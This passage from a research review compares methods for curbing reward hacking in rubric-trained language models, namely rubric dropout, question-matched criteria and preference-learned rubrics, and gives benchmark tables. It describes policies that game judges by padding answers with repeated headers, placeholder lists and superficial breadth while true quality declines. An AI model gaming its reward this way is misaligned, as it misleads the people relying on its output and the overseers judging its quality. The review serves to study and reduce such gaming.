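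The experiments used medical and science answers, not full research reports. Yang and colleagues trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models on questions from HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. With the full rubric, the largest model's score from the stronger judge on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

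The table shows the stronger judge's scores with the full rubric and with about half the criteria dropped. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Test and model size | Peak, full rubric | Peak, half dropped | Late average, full rubric | Late average, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
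| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA, 8B | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA, 4B | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Peak scores with and without dropout differed much less than the late averages did, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained at most 2.3 points from dropout. But finding the peak may require a better judge, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

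The largest gain on HealthBench-Hard, 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran that setting twice, and the other run averaged 23.1, slightly below the 23.2 for the full rubric. The ResearchQA gains are more convincing because all three model sizes improved, both with half the criteria dropped and with about 30% dropped. But each of those results comes from a single run.

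#### Why random dropping does not price length

At step 600, the largest model gained most on ResearchQA criteria that call for analysis. With half the criteria dropped, the share that the stronger judge accepted rose from 41.9% to 55.9% for comparisons and from 52.4% to 64.8% for limitations, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% for examples. This might indicate more depth, but the 4-billion-parameter model showed no such gain at the same dropout rate.

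With the full rubric, every science answer from the largest model reached the length limit late in training, and many answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Dropout kept the policy's output more varied, but it doesn't increase the penalty for extra text. It drops a brevity criterion as often as any other, so the average balance between brevity and content stays about the same.

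The mathematics points the same way. If the system drops each criterion with probability *f*, an answer's lead over its group average shrinks on average to (1 − *f*) times its original size, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. That division removes a common scale factor, so the main effect is noise:

*variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of (criterion weight × answer's lead on that criterion)²*

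If half the criteria drop out, a four-point lead from one heavy criterion has a variance of 4, while the same lead from four one-point criteria has a variance of 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that exploit a single criterion, though they present this as intuition. If they are right, dropout may do little against superficial breadth, because a lead built on many brief mentions is less noisy than one built on a single heavily weighted piece of analysis.

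A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. If three criteria repeat the same demand and each is dropped independently half the time, all three disappear together one time in eight. As a block, they disappear about half the time. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons, Block Dropout scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The largest gain again comes from the medical setting with two runs of each method, and averaging those runs reduces it to about 0.9. Block Dropout can also remove the restraint on length. In the nursemaid's elbow rubric, both brevity criteria belong to the same block, so neither applies on about half the steps.

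Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differed most. DR Tulu uses a similar signal to choose which added criteria to keep. The medical model's late average was 27.0 with this weighting, compared with 28.2 for the ordinary reward. The difference comes from single runs and could be noise, but it suggests that criteria that separate answers well are not necessarily the ones worth rewarding.

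### Criteria that match the question

If the question made the rubric's requirements clear, a policy would have less incentive to cover extra topics in case the rubric rewards them. *DEEPRUBRIC* tries to make the requirements clear by writing each question and its criteria from the same evidence.

The process begins with a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. A language model divides the topic into narrower and narrower questions and finds documents for each. The tree typically ends in about 39 narrow questions. The model chooses about five that fit together, combines them into one research question, and writes criteria from the evidence attached to them. Each research question has about seven criteria after checking.

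A question and its criteria didn't always match, even when they were based on the same evidence. A second model, GPT-5.1, checked 9,838 examples and revised 91.5% of them. In 56.4% of the revisions, the main reason was a mismatch between the question and the criteria.

Two features of these rubrics should discourage superficial breadth. About 42% of the criteria require reasoning, such as a comparison or synthesis, and the judge is instructed not to reward a report for merely mentioning related topics. However, the process does little to penalise padding directly. GPT-5.1 is instructed to treat negative weights as a problem unless they are clearly justified, and removing them was the main reason for 8.2% of the revisions.

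The table shows how scores changed during reinforcement learning for DR Tulu and the *DEEPRUBRIC* agent. Answer precision and citation recall come from ScholarQA-CS2, and the other measures come from DeepResearch Bench.

| Measure | DR Tulu | DEEPRUBRIC agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer precision | 91.0 → 98.8 | 94.2 → 94.0 |
| Citation recall | 51.6 → 71.6 | 61.4 → 72.2 |
| Comprehensiveness | 36.3 → 44.2 | 33.8 → 41.7 |
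| Depth | 35.3 → 44.5 | 36.0 → 41.8 |
| Readability | 39.5 → 42.4 | 40.1 → 42.5 |

Both agents' reports gained depth as well as coverage, so training on rubrics doesn't necessarily make reports shallower. But neither result separates the effect of the criteria from that of the rest of training, and only DR Tulu's reports became more relevant.

A better test kept the questions the same and changed only the criteria. After 75 training steps, the agent averaged 67.1 on three benchmarks with the matched criteria, 64.8 with criteria that a model wrote from the question alone, and 63.3 with criteria that also drew on a search. This supports matching criteria to the question. The search lowered the score here but helped in the experiments of Shao and colleagues. Differences of a point or two may depend on the details of the setup or on chance.

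In one example of what better synthesis could look like, the *DEEPRUBRIC* agent grouped large consulting firms by role, such as building platforms or advising on strategy, when summarising their artificial intelligence work. DR Tulu mostly gathered evidence firm by firm. The *DEEPRUBRIC* agent's report scored 47.6 for depth, compared with 33.8 for DR Tulu's. The researchers chose this example, so the gap may be unusually large.

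Matching the criteria to the question didn't stop reports from growing. As training continued from step 190 to step 285, the ScholarQA-CS2 score fell from 86.3 to 84.6. The researchers compare this to the later stages of DR Tulu's training, when longer answers contained more claims with poor support. They used the version from step 140 for their final evaluation.

### Criteria learned from readers

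A rubric might penalise padding more reliably if it reflected which reports people prefer. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected more than 5,000 research questions, each with two full reports. At least three experts compared each pair and chose the better report by majority vote.

The researchers then trained a model to write rubrics. For each question, the model proposes a rubric, and a judge uses it to score both reports. The model receives +1 if the experts' preferred report scores higher and −1 otherwise. It also earns a reward for the rubric's quality, which a language model rates, and loses a point if the format is invalid.

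With a 30-billion-parameter model, the rubrics matched the experts' judgments on 58.5% of pairs before this training and 65.7% afterwards. Rubrics written by GPT-5 when prompted matched on 60.8%, and a general rubric written by people matched on 48.8%, no better than chance. The task was difficult because Lv and colleagues deliberately kept pairs in which both reports were good, but even the best rubrics failed to match the experts on about a third of pairs.

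That selection also gave the model few chances to learn how strongly readers dislike padding and superficial breadth, because the researchers removed reports that gathered material superficially without coherent reasoning before the experts saw any. Rubrics trained on preferences could also favour length. The experts considered completeness, and the older reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied had learned from human preferences to favour long answers.

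Research agents trained with the learned rubrics scored higher on DeepResearch Bench, both when one agent did all the work and when several shared it. The benchmark grades reports on comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, so a higher score doesn't show that the reports contained less padding.

### What each repair changed

The table compares the repairs by the result that best isolates each one's effect.

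| Repair | Type of text | Best-supported change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for precision as well as coverage (Ryu and colleagues) | Short answers | 2.6 times shorter at similar coverage | Coverage reward alone |
| Criteria revised during training (Shao and colleagues) | Full reports | Up to 2 points on benchmarks | Starting criteria alone |
| Half the criteria dropped at random (Yang and colleagues) | Medical and science answers | 2 to 7 points on ResearchQA late in training | Full rubric at every step |
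| Criteria matched to the question (*DEEPRUBRIC*) | Full reports | 2.3 to 3.8 points on benchmarks | Same questions with other criteria |
| Criteria learned from preferences (Lv and colleagues) | Full reports | 7 points more agreement with experts | Same model before training |

Only the precision reward has a controlled result for length, from short answers. It is also the only one of the five that penalizes each unnecessary sentence. The evidence on relevance is weaker. DR Tulu's reports became more relevant over the full course of reinforcement learning, but the comparison between revised and fixed criteria covers only benchmark scores. For depth, the most specific evidence is that reports included more comparisons and limitations under Rubric Dropout. This increase appeared in the largest model but not in the 4-billion-parameter one at the same dropout rate.
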